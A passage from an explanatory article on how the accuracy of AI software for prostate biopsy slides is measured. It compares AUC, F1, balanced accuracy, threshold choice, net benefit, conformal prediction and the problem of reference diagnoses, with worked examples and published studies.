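| Pattern of scores | 285 cancers score above every benign core; the other 15 fall evenly among the benign cores | 1,615 benign cores score below every cancer; the other 85 fall evenly among the cancers |
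| AUC | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| False alarms at 95% sensitivity | 0 | about 81 |
| False alarms at 99% sensitivity | about 1,360 | about 84 |

Tool C separates 285 of the cancers from benign tissue very well, but it ranks the last 15 no better than chance. To catch 12 of those 15, the laboratory has to lower the threshold until the software flags four-fifths of the benign cores. Tool D scores a few benign cores as high as cancers, but it scores no cancer as low as most of the benign cores. Tool C is clearly better at 95% sensitivity and Tool D is clearly better at 99%, but the AUC doesn't distinguish between them.

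Tool C's pattern is plausible. Models tend to misclassify rare subtypes, and software that had seen few examples of one in training might behave this way. According to Patel and colleagues, prostate models now routinely reach an AUC above 0.98, and studies across several centres report 0.99 or more. But even software with an AUC of 0.99 could rank one cancer in 50 no better than chance.

One remedy is the partial AUC, which covers only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity. That would separate Tools C and D. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it lacks the plain meaning of the full AUC and because someone has to justify the minimum.

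### Balanced accuracy and F1

Balanced accuracy, another common summary, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Tool B scores higher on it, 96.5% to 89.5%, and the program that calls everything benign scores only 50%. But balanced accuracy also sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm. With 300 cancers and 1,700 benign cores, one miss counts as much as 5.7 false alarms. If 5% of the cores had cancer, one miss would count as much as 19. This weighting depends on the make-up of the test set, not on what happens to patients.

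The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity, and equals 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN). Because it weighs false positives and false negatives equally, Tool A again scores higher, 0.86 to 0.85. F1 also ignores true negatives, so adding 10,000 benign cores that the software correctly classifies would not change it. If "benign" is treated as the category to detect, Tool A's F1 rises from 0.86 to 0.98, even though none of its answers change.

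Van Calster and colleagues judge each of their 32 measures on two requirements. A measure should give its best result when the software's probabilities are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance or properly weigh the harm of errors, without mixing the two. F1 is the only measure that fails both, but it remains popular. For example, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Current Applications and Future Directions of Artificial Intelligence in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, list it among the measures they looked for when choosing studies to review.

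### What published studies report

In medical research, "diagnostic accuracy" covers several measures, including sensitivity, specificity and the AUC. A study of diagnostic accuracy may therefore never mention the share of slides classified correctly, and "high diagnostic accuracy" in a conclusion can refer to almost any of these measures.

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, pooled results for slide-reading software across all diseases. They found 100 studies published up to June 2022 and calculated a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and a mean specificity of 93.3%. In the 2,000-core example, a tool with those figures would miss 11 cancers and raise 114 false alarms. The eight urology models, six of them for prostate cancer, had a mean sensitivity of 95% and a mean specificity of 96%.

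Those numbers are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Only 48 of the 100 studies could be included in the calculation, mainly because so many papers left out their counts of true and false positives and negatives, which the researchers had to request by writing to authors. Some studies counted slides, others tiles or single pixels. The median test set was 113 slides among studies where that figure was available. For the 48 models that detected cancer, the paper also gives a mean sensitivity of 92% and a mean specificity of 89%, lower than the headline figures, apparently because these are simpler averages.

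Of the 48 pooled studies, 47 had at least one area where the risk of bias was high or unclear, or where the results might not apply to ordinary patients. Patient selection was the most affected area, with a high or unclear risk of bias in 42 studies. Typically the researchers had not taken cases at random or in sequence, or didn't explain how they had chosen them. In some papers, it was unclear whether the test included slides used for training. McGenity and colleagues warn that studies without these faults might produce lower figures. They also suspect that studies with poor results went unpublished.

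There is more evidence now than in 2022, but it has the same weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnostic Pathology*, a systematic review from 2026, rated most of its 13 studies at moderate risk of bias, mainly because they used old slides and did no testing at outside institutions. Alwahaibi reviewed prostate biopsy software the same year but did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in design, data and methods.

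An earlier meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy* (Morozov, Taratkin and colleagues, 2023), did pool prostate studies. It reported a summary AUC of 0.99 and concluded that the software's accuracy was comparable to expert pathologists'. This is the meta-analysis that *Beyond PSA* cites, so its 24 studies include one with a specificity of only 68%, which its conclusion does not mention.

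Some papers report accuracy first. *Beyond PSA*, for example, gives an accuracy of 97.4% for DeepGleason, a grading system from 2024, before giving a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98% for telling benign from malignant samples. If all three figures describe the same task, most of the test samples must have been benign, because the accuracy is much closer to the specificity than to the sensitivity. The accuracy figure alone does not show that the software missed about one malignant sample in 17.

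Saraf and colleagues are more forthcoming and give the counts in their abstract. The software flagged all 109 malignant slides and left 38 of the 41 benign slides unflagged, so it made three errors in 150, for an accuracy of 98%. The majority verdict of 11 pathologists had four errors, two of them missed cancers. Only four of the 109 malignant slides were Grade Group 1, while 38 were Grade Group 5. The cancers pathologists overlook are mostly tiny foci of the lowest grade, so perfect sensitivity on this set is little evidence that the software would catch them.

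A reader can use the counts to estimate how the software would perform in a more typical laboratory, where a smaller share of cores contain cancer. If sensitivity stayed at 100% and specificity at 92.7%, the software would wrongly flag about 124 of the 2,000 cores. Its PPV would fall from 97% in the test to 71%, and its accuracy from 98% to 94%.

The developers also mixed up two denominators. They had set a limit of false positives in no more than 5% of all cases, and they report narrowly exceeding it with a rate of 7.3%. But that rate is three of the 41 benign slides. Three of all 150 slides is 2%, which is well within the limit as they worded it. On a test set with fewer cancers, the same specificity could have put the rate above 5%.

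*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends STARD, an older reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and 18 items were added or modified. Several items, old and new, bear on the choice of metric. Researchers following *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* should state the threshold, why they chose it and whether they fixed it in advance. They should also report how severe the disease was among patients who had it, and whether the proportion of patients with disease matches what the software would encounter in use. The results should include a cross-tabulation of the software's calls against the reference diagnosis, and a confidence interval for each estimate.

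The cross-tabulation is the most valuable of these because a reader can use it to calculate all five percentages at the study's threshold, as well as F1. STARD-AI doesn't rank the metrics, though. Its item on titles and abstracts calls for at least one measure of accuracy, in the broad sense, so an abstract that reports only an AUC would satisfy it. That is unfortunate, because abstracts carry a lot of weight. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, call the quality of the evidence in them "profoundly important".

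Even a complete report can't show whether patients benefit. Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, mapped 2,892 papers and placed prostate pathology among the applications closest to supervised use. They attribute this more to features such as standardised images, outside testing and continued human oversight than to high scores.

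### The statisticians' objection to sensitivity

Van Calster and colleagues also reject replacing accuracy with a minimum sensitivity. They consider a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" reasonable only at first sight, because the threshold needed to meet it can vary greatly with specificity and prevalence. For example, requiring 99% sensitivity produces 84 false alarms with Tool D and 1,360 with Tool C. A laboratory using Tool C might do better to accept 95% and have pathologists read every slide. A minimum sensitivity is meant to reflect how much a missed cancer matters, but the same minimum implies a different trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms for each tool.

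Their deeper objection is to accuracy, sensitivity and other measures that count right and wrong calls at a threshold without weighing the harm each kind of error does. Software can score better on such measures by giving wrong probabilities. For example, a laboratory might want to flag any core with more than a 10% chance of cancer, and have 100 doubtful cores that each have a 20% chance. Software that correctly gives each core a 20% probability flags all 100, and 80 of the flags are false alarms. Software that wrongly gives each core 5% flags none and misses 20 cancers, yet it is 80% accurate while the first program is 20% accurate. Sensitivity has the opposite flaw, because software that exaggerated every risk would never miss a cancer.

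Van Calster and colleagues saw this happen with real patients when they tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The model's probabilities were too low, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When they corrected the probabilities, sensitivity and NPV rose but specificity, PPV and accuracy fell, so the model looked worse by accuracy even though its probabilities had improved.

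*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting four things instead. The first two are the AUC and a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with what happened. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cores it gives a 20% probability contain cancer. The other two are a graph of the scores for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from cancers found, using a stated weight for each false alarm. Sensitivity and specificity can be reported as a supplement. An earlier version of the guide made the same four recommendations.

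This differs from the advice of McGenity and colleagues, who want every pathology study to report sensitivity, specificity and the raw counts. They disagree partly because the statisticians have in mind a model that gives a doctor a probability to act on, while a slide-screening product may show the pathologist only a flag, at a threshold the vendor has fixed. Calibration is of little use to a pathologist who never sees a probability, and the AUC averages over thresholds the laboratory can't select. For that laboratory, the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms at the fixed threshold are the most direct evidence available.

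For a product with an adjustable threshold, the statisticians' argument is stronger. The graph of scores would have shown immediately that 15 of the cancers Tool C examined had scores similar to those of benign cores. A laboratory could use the graph to identify cancers that no sensible threshold would catch, and have someone examine those slides before deciding whether to buy the tool.

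## Setting the threshold for calling a slide suspicious

Tools A and B could be the same product at two thresholds. A laboratory that can adjust the threshold could also choose others, and this table adds three invented examples for the same 2,000 cores.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
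| 0.70 (Tool A) | 60 | 17 | 80% | 99% | |
| 0.55 | 15 | 45 | 95% | 97.4% | 0.6 |
| 0.40 (Tool B) | 3 | 102 | 99% | 94% | 4.75 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 340 | 99.7% | 80% | 119 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 850 | 100% | 50% | 510 |

Each row is one point on the ROC curve. The curve rises steeply at first, where lowering the threshold finds many cancers and adds few false alarms, and then flattens. Finding the last cancer adds 510 false alarms because that cancer scores no higher than a typical benign core.

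Real software shows the same trade-off, at a rate that varies between laboratories. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on slides for which pathologists had ordered immunohistochemical staining, so the slides were harder to diagnose than average. A flag from the model meant that the stain should be ordered.

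| Threshold | Norway (105 cancer, 129 benign) | France (46 cancer, 66 benign) | Switzerland (99 cancer, 65 benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 missed, 9 false alarms | 3 missed, 3 false alarms | 10 missed, 11 false alarms |
| 0.20 | 5 missed, 14 false alarms | 0 missed, 6 false alarms | 7 missed, 11 false alarms |
| 0.01 | 0 missed, 25 false alarms | 0 missed, 19 false alarms | 0 missed, 31 false alarms |

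In Norway, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.01 caught nine more cancers but also raised 16 more false alarms. In France, a threshold of 0.40 caught every cancer with no extra false alarms, so lowering it to 0.01 would have led to 16 more stains without finding any more cancers.

Most of the cancers missed at a threshold of 0.50 were tiny and low-grade, but three of the Norwegian ones were Grade Group 4 or 5, on slides with crushed and folded tissue. The model flagged all three at 0.01. A false alarm also did little harm here, because the pathologist had ordered the stain anyway. Both are reasons to use a very low threshold for this task.

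### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

To choose a threshold, a laboratory has to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. If *p* is the share of cores with cancer, the expected cost per core is:

expected cost = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold shrinks the first term and increases the second. The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the share of benign cores flagged. Lowering the threshold pays for as long as the slope is steeper than a certain value, and the best threshold is where the two are equal:

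best slope = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The first bracket is the ratio of benign cores to cancers, here 1,700 ÷ 300, or 5.67. Tool B's sensitivity is 19 points higher than Tool A's, and it flags 5 points more of the benign cores, so the slope between them is 19 ÷ 5, or 3.8. Dividing 5.67 by 3.8 gives about 1.5, which means Tool B is better if a miss counts as more than about 1.5 false alarms. The counts give the same break-even point, since Tool B produces 85 more false alarms and 57 fewer misses.

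That figure is an average over the range between the two settings. A threshold of 0.55 already finds 45 of the 57 cancers with only 28 false alarms, and it does better than both tools if a miss counts as three false alarms. Among the five rows, Tool B's setting is best when a miss counts as about 5 to 119 false alarms, so a pathologist who equates a miss with 10 false alarms and one who equates it with 100 would pick the same threshold.

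If only 5% of a laboratory's cores had cancer, the benign-to-cancer ratio would be 19, and each extra cancer found would bring more than three times as many false alarms. If the weights given to a missed cancer and a false alarm stayed the same, then under this rule the laboratory should set a higher threshold and accept a lower sensitivity.

Net benefit, the measure of clinical utility that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, makes the same comparison in units of cancers found. For *N* cores:

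net benefit = TP ÷ *N* − (FP ÷ *N*) × [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)]

Here *t* is the probability of cancer at which flagging a core and leaving it unflagged seem equally good. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, *t* is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and each false alarm subtracts one-twentieth of a cancer from the number found. Tool B then scores (297 − 5.1) ÷ 2,000, or 0.146, and Tool A scores 0.120. Flagging every core scores 0.108, so both tools do better at this weighting. But if a miss counts as much as more than about 533 false alarms, flagging every core scores higher than Tool B.

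The laboratory could skip the curve and flag every core scoring above *t* if the software's scores were accurate probabilities, but often they aren't. In the three laboratories that Blilie and colleagues studied, 56 slides scored between 0.01 and 0.20, and 12 of them (21%) had cancer. That is slightly more than would be expected even if all 56 had scored 0.20. The numbers are small and the slides were unusually hard, but a laboratory should check how often its own slides scoring around 0.20 have cancer before relying on that score.

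Both formulas also weight every missed cancer equally, whatever its grade. A laboratory could instead count misses by grade and give each grade its own weight.

### What each way of working needs

When prescreening leaves unflagged slides unread, no pathologist can catch a cancer the tool misses, while a false alarm only means that a pathologist reads a core she would have read without the tool. At Tool B's threshold, 1,601 of the 2,000 cores go unread. If a benign core takes half a minute to read, this saves about 13 hours but misses three cancers. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovers two of the three with 238 more readings, or about an hour of a pathologist's time per cancer. Few laboratories would refuse that, which is why prescreening needs near-perfect sensitivity. Even the last cancer takes 510 readings to recover, or just over four hours.

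On a second read, a flag helps only if the pathologist has overlooked a cancer. If she overlooks 2% of the 300 cancers, or six, and her misses are independent of the software's, Tool A would catch 4.8 of the six on average and Tool B 5.9. Moving from A to B then catches about one more cancer for 85 extra false alarms, instead of 57 more. Each false alarm also takes longer, since she has to reopen a finished case and perhaps order a stain. A second read therefore needs few false alarms, which favours a higher threshold. But overlooked cancers are mostly tiny and probably score low, so if the threshold is too high, the software will flag only obvious tumours that she has already found.

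In concurrent reading, the threshold has to balance false alarms, which interrupt the pathologist, against missed flags, which can falsely reassure her. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* describes a case of false reassurance in prostate MRI. A less experienced radiologist rated a subtle finding as equivocal, then downgraded it after the software gave it a low score. The biopsy showed Grade Group 2 cancer. The researchers suggest that concurrent use may have contributed to a drop in sensitivity, and that software might work better as an additional reader where finding cancer is the priority. Reading slides is a different task, but pathologists could be swayed in the same way.

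One threshold is unlikely to suit all three uses. Saraf and colleagues suggest that their software could highlight suspicious areas before a pathologist reads the slide or serve as a safety check afterwards, but they report one set of error counts for both.

### The claim that most slides could go unread

Campanella, Hanna and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering reported in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (2019) that, with AI prescreening, pathologists could ignore more than 75% of prostate slides "while retaining 100% sensitivity".

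The study used 44,732 slides of prostate, skin and lymph node tissue from 15,187 patients. The researchers kept slides with the air bubbles, folds and blurring found in ordinary practice, and removed fewer than ten slides because of heavy pen marks. The hospital's own laboratory had made 12,132 of the prostate slides, of which 2,402 had cancer. The researchers split these 12,132 slides by patient, with 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Other institutions had sent another 12,727 prostate slides for a second opinion, and the researchers used these only for testing.

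As in their 2018 work, the researchers trained the model using only the diagnosis on record and the most suspicious tiles on each slide. They penalised missed cancers more heavily than false alarms, so they had already favoured sensitivity before choosing a threshold. They also added a second network that processed the ten most suspicious tiles in sequence and produced a single score for the slide. This raised the AUC on the 1,784 test slides from 0.986 to 0.991. They rejected another way of combining the tiles because it missed too many cancers, although it drastically reduced false alarms.

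The software performed worse on unfamiliar images. When the researchers rescanned 1,274 of the test slides on another manufacturer's scanner, the AUC fell by about 3 percentage points. They noticed differences in brightness, contrast and sharpness that might explain the drop. On the slides from other institutions, the AUC fell by about 6 points, mostly because specificity was lower.

The 75% figure comes from the hospital's own test slides, scanned on its usual scanner. About 80% of the hospital's slides had no cancer, so no software could set aside much more than 75% without also setting aside slides with cancer. The sensitivity is per case, not per slide.

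This may reconcile the claim with the 12 missed cancer slides and 72 false alarms that the paper lists for the same test set. If a fifth of the test slides had cancer, those errors would leave about 77% of slides unflagged, so some of the 12 could be among the slides that pathologists were supposed to ignore. On review, a specialist found that three of the 12 had no cancer, three had atypical glands that fell short of a diagnosis, and six had very small cancers. A man who also had cancer on a flagged slide would still be diagnosed, but his report might understate how many cores were positive.

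Campanella and colleagues define "clinical grade" as 100% sensitivity with an acceptable number of false alarms. They assume that a team of specialists with access to stains makes no errors, so software can at best match them. This demanding standard makes the choice of threshold decisive, but the paper describes no threshold fixed beforehand. For the skin and lymph node slides, it gives thresholds of 0.025 and 0.21, which look like values taken from the test results. Two of the researchers had co-founded Paige, which sells Paige Prostate.

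### Why the threshold has to come first

Setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring cancer after a test is finished always gives 100% sensitivity on that test, but the result is a poor guide to sensitivity on the next batch of slides. If that batch comes from the same source, each new cancer has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of scoring lower than all *n* cancers in the first batch and being missed. With 300 cancers in each batch, the software would miss about one new cancer on average and have an even chance of missing at least one.

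A threshold chosen at one laboratory can miss a much larger share of cancers at another. In France, Blilie and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.40 caught all 46 cancers, a sensitivity of 100%. By the formula, it should miss about 2% of new cancers from the same source. But the counts at 0.50 and 0.20 show that it would have missed between five and nine of 105 cancers in Norway and between seven and ten of 99 in Switzerland, or roughly 5% to 10% of the cancers on those laboratories' hardest slides.

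Blilie and colleagues' preferred threshold of 0.01 has a milder form of the problem, because they compared thresholds from 0.50 down to 0.01 on the evaluation slides themselves. The threshold is a round number and missed none of 250 cancers across three laboratories, which is reassuring. But even if they had fixed it beforehand, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.2%.

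To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the threshold on one set of slides and measure sensitivity on another. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for the same software, describes this approach. The researchers train the software on development slides and check each version on tuning slides, which come from other laboratories and scanners. They set every threshold using only those two groups. Once further changes stop helping, they freeze the design before running the software on the validation slides, and no adjustments are allowed afterwards.

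Sensitivity measured this way may well be below 100%, but it is a fair estimate for similar slides. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of cancers requires testing it on about 300 cancers if it misses none, or about 470 if it misses one.

### Letting the software abstain

With a single threshold, the software must classify every slide, even those with uncertain, mid-range scores. Conformal prediction lets the software leave such slides to a pathologist and sets a mathematical limit on how often its remaining classifications are wrong. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied it to prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*.

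The method needs a calibration set, meaning slides with known diagnoses that played no part in training. For each new slide, the software tries out both labels. It asks how many of the calibration cancers looked as little like cancer as this slide does, and how many of the benign ones looked as little like benign tissue. At 95% confidence, it rules out a label if the answer is 5% or less. Here are three invented slides, with 100 calibration slides of each kind:

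| Score of new slide | Calibration cancers scoring as low or lower | Benign calibration slides scoring as high or higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 40 | Benign |
| 0.20 | 6 | 9 | Either is possible, so a pathologist decides |
| 0.30 | 8 | 2 | Cancer |

The software effectively has two thresholds and makes no call on slides that score between them. It can also rule out both labels for a slide, which suggests that the slide is unlike any in the calibration set. Requiring higher confidence widens the gap between the thresholds and sends more slides to the pathologist.

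Olsson and colleagues trained their software on 6,951 slides from a Swedish screening trial, calibrated it on 837 more and set the confidence at 99.9%. They then tested it on new slides from the same laboratory and scanners, and on a collection of unusual tissue, such as rare cancer types and harmless conditions that resemble cancer.

| Test slides | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Slides referred to a human |
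|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same trial | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with unusual tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

Ten of the 14 errors on the trial slides were missed cancers. Conformal prediction reduced the missed cancers to one, partly because the software classified fewer slides. The final error rate depends on how well pathologists read the 175 slides referred to them. The software called 316 slides benign, including the missed cancer, so a laboratory using it for prescreening could have left 40% of the slides unread. That is well below 75%, but 45% of these slides had cancer, so there were fewer benign slides to set aside.

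The 99.9% figure is also more precise than the calibration set can support. Only 366 of the 837 calibration slides had cancer, and a new slide with cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of looking less like cancer than all of them. The real limit on the share of cancers missed is therefore nearer 0.3% than 0.1%. The result is consistent with this, since one of the 354 cancers was missed, or 0.28%. The table shows 0.1% because it divides by all 794 slides.

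On the unusual tissue, the software correctly labelled 33 slides without help, all of them cancers. It did not clear any of the harmless lookalikes, which is safe but would have saved a pathologist no time on those slides.

The mathematical limit holds only if new slides resemble the calibration slides. When Olsson and colleagues trained the software on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another, errors exceeded the permitted rate at every confidence level. The limit also failed on slides from two outside hospitals. However, a statistical comparison with the calibration results detected the change of scanner with only 49 slides, and the two hospitals with 10 and 12. A laboratory could run this check before relying on the software, and recalibrate it if the slides differ.

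*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the conformal prediction guarantee can also fail when the mix of diagnoses changes, and recommends adjusting the calibration set to match the expected mix. Olsson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by calibrating cancer and benign slides separately, so a change in the share of cancers alone should not break the guarantee, but a shift towards smaller cancers still could. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that a limit on average errors doesn't apply to each subgroup. A tool could therefore stay within its error limit for cancers overall and still miss far too many tiny ones.

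Researchers have since applied these ideas to grading. *Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status* uses conformal prediction to give a set of possible grades instead of one. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) combined five large pathology models and referred slides when their joint prediction was uncertain. On a public set of prostate biopsies, a wrongly graded slide had a higher uncertainty score than a correctly graded one about 82% of the time. The researchers chose the referral cut-off on validation slides and applied it unchanged to the test slides, where grading improved on the slides that were not referred.

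Tchokponhoue and colleagues' method does not guarantee an error rate. Training pushes the five models to agree with one another, which improved grading, but they caution that too much agreement can make the measure of uncertainty unreliable. If all five models confidently made the same mistake, the slide would not go to a pathologist.

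## Fixing the reference diagnosis and the unit of counting

To count missed cancers, researchers must decide which slides contain cancer, and that decision can change the results as much as the software does. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, tested a program on biopsy slides from a hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. Two pathologists read the same scans separately, and the researchers scored the program against each.

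| Reference | Slides with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist I | 175 of 339 | 5 | 9 | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Pathologist II | 128 of 337 | 2 | 51 | 98.4% | 75.6% |

The software's calls are the same in both rows, apart from two slides that Pathologist II did not grade. Pathologist II diagnosed cancer on 47 fewer slides, so about 40 flags that count as correct in the first row become false alarms in the second.

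### What can serve as the reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the original report in the hospital's records. The pathologist who wrote it could look at every section, order stains and consult colleagues, so it often rests on more evidence than a later review of one scan. But it also preserves that pathologist's mistakes, and it can include findings that are absent from the scan given to the software. Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, compared Paige Prostate with the original reports on 1,876 cores at Yale. The laboratory had cut each core at five depths and stained three of them with H&E, but the researchers scanned only the middle one. In 19 of the cores that the software left unflagged, the reported cancer or atypia did not appear on the scanned section.

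An expert panel can read exactly what the software reads, without knowing the software's answer, but researchers must choose whose diagnosis counts as the reference. Saraf and colleagues used two genitourinary pathologists, who settled their disagreements by consensus. A majority of 11 other pathologists in that study were counted as missing two cancers because their diagnoses differed from those of the two specialists.

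*Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for the ProMort study of archived biopsies, instead has one principal pathologist set the reference. The researchers keep other pathologists' differing opinions to measure how much those opinions vary. According to *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), which reports the results, they chose this pathologist for consistency, because they had that person's readings for at least 96% of the samples. The drawback is that any habits particular to that pathologist count as correct.

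Blilie and colleagues list several ways that IHC can mislead, although it seems more objective. Some harmless conditions, including atrophy and adenosis, can lack basal-cell staining in places, and a few cancers stain as though they had basal cells. In the three laboratories they studied, pathologists also ordered IHC for only 7% to 22% of slides. It can settle a suspicion of cancer, but it can't reveal a focus on a slide for which nobody thought to order it.

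Muhammad Ali and colleagues think that patients' outcomes must eventually replace subjective readings as the test of such software. That makes sense for grading, which is meant to predict how a cancer will behave. Follow-up works less well as a test of detection, because the needle may have missed a cancer found later, and an overlooked Grade Group 1 focus may never cause symptoms. It is more useful for choosing which old slides to reread, which is how Wolters and colleagues used it.

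### How disagreement limits measured sensitivity

Specialists often disagree about the smallest foci. In *Variability in diagnostic opinion among pathologists for single small atypical foci* (2010), van der Kwast, Evans and colleagues asked five specialists to diagnose 20 biopsies with small atypical foci, most under a millimetre across. All five agreed on only seven biopsies. On another five biopsies, their diagnoses ranged from benign to cancer.

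The specialists' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.39. Seven pathologists from a European screening trial reached only 0.21 on the same biopsies. The specialists also diagnosed cancer more often, in 49% of their readings compared with 32% for the trial pathologists. A specialist panel might therefore include more tiny cancers in the reference, which would give the software more chances to miss one.

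Larger amounts of tissue are easier to diagnose. In *Reliability of whole mount radical prostatectomy histopathology as the ground truth*, two pathologists examined 74 slides from ten surgically removed prostates and always agreed on whether cancer was present.

Suppose one expert's diagnoses are the reference for a test set with 300 cancers, and 30 of these are tiny foci that a second expert would call cancer only half the time. The second expert would disagree with the reference on about 15 of them, which gives her a sensitivity of 95% even if she agreed on all the others. Software as good as she is would score the same. Software that scored 99% might be better at recognising cancer, or it might have learned the first expert's habits. A difference of two or three percentage points between products means little if the reference is this uncertain.

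### Re-reading only the disagreements

When software misses a cancer in the reference, researchers want to check whether the cancer was really there. At a threshold of 0.50, the model that Blilie and colleagues tested missed 22 of 250 cancers, a sensitivity of 91.2%. A pathologist re-read those 22 slides, mixed with 12 others so that he could not tell which were which. He called one benign and 16 atypical or suspicious. Removing these 17 from the cancers would raise the sensitivity to 97.9%.

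Blilie and colleagues were right to keep the original diagnoses in their calculation, because nobody had re-read the 228 cancers that the software flagged, and some of those might have looked doubtful too.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the practice of revising only the disputed results "discrepant resolution" and advises against it. Here is its worked example, recast as 220 slides:

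| Software | Original report | Slides | Slides that truly have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | 40 | 39 |
| Cancer | Benign | 5 | 5 |
| Benign | Cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Benign | Benign | 171 | 6 |

The software flags 44 of the 51 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. If experts re-read only the nine disputed slides and get every one right, they confirm five cancers that the software caught and one that it missed. The researchers then assume that all 40 slides flagged by both contain cancer and that all 171 cleared by both are benign. The apparent sensitivity is 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, because the six cancers that both missed are counted as benign.

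The revision can only turn disagreements between the software and the report into agreements. Even settling each disagreement by coin toss would make the software appear more accurate. The more cancers the software and the report both miss, the larger the bias. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a related problem in cancer screening trials, where the bias also depends partly on how often two tests miss the same case.

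The remedy is to also re-read some of the slides on which the software and the pathologist agreed. If experts checked a random third of the 171 slides that both called benign and found two cancers, the researchers could estimate that the 171 included six. The FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity when no adequate reference exists. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evaluating laboratory tests, gives similar advice. By that standard, many published sensitivities for biopsy software are rates of agreement with a pathologist.

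The Erbil slides show how a cancer missed by both pathologists could go unnoticed. Muhammad Ali and colleagues asked a third pathologist to re-read nine slides on which at least two of three AI models had made a serious error, judged against each of the two original pathologists' readings. Both original pathologists had called eight of the nine slides benign. The third, who did not know the earlier readings, called all eight cancer, seven of them high-grade.

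He may have been wrong. Many of the slides were badly stained, he wanted IHC on all nine, and he called the choice between inflammation and cancer in part of one slide "more or less a coin-toss decision". But these slides were reviewed again only because the software had disagreed with the two pathologists. A similar slide that the software also called benign would not have qualified for this review.

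### Cancers that three pathologists missed

da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, used a version of discrepant resolution with a partial safeguard. They ran Paige Prostate on biopsies from 100 consecutive men at a Brazilian hospital. Doctors had sampled six regions of each prostate, usually with two cores per region, and the researchers analysed each region as one "part". Two central pathologists re-read the slides without knowing the local pathologist's diagnosis and agreed on an answer for each part.

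If the software agreed with the pathologists, the researchers accepted the pathologists' answer as the reference diagnosis. If not, they cut new sections, stained them with IHC and had the pathologists decide again. They did this for 41 of the 579 parts, after correcting a transcription error.

| | Software | Two central pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed parts judged correctly | 12 | 29 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 94% |
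| Specificity | 93% | nearly 100% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |

The pathologists were right in most of the disputes and had higher accuracy, but the software had higher sensitivity. It missed two of the 175 parts with cancer or a suspicious lesion, while the pathologists missed 11. The software's other 27 errors were false alarms, and atrophy caused about half of these.

All 11 lesions were under a millimetre long, and nine were Grade Group 1. For three men, the newly found focus was the only one in the biopsy, so their benign diagnosis would have changed. A fourth man had cancer in one part of the biopsy and previously known ASAP in another. A urological specialist later looked at these four men's scans without IHC. He called one focus cancer and wanted staining before deciding on the other three. Whether the software had found cancers or raised false alarms therefore depended on the reference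 diagnosis.

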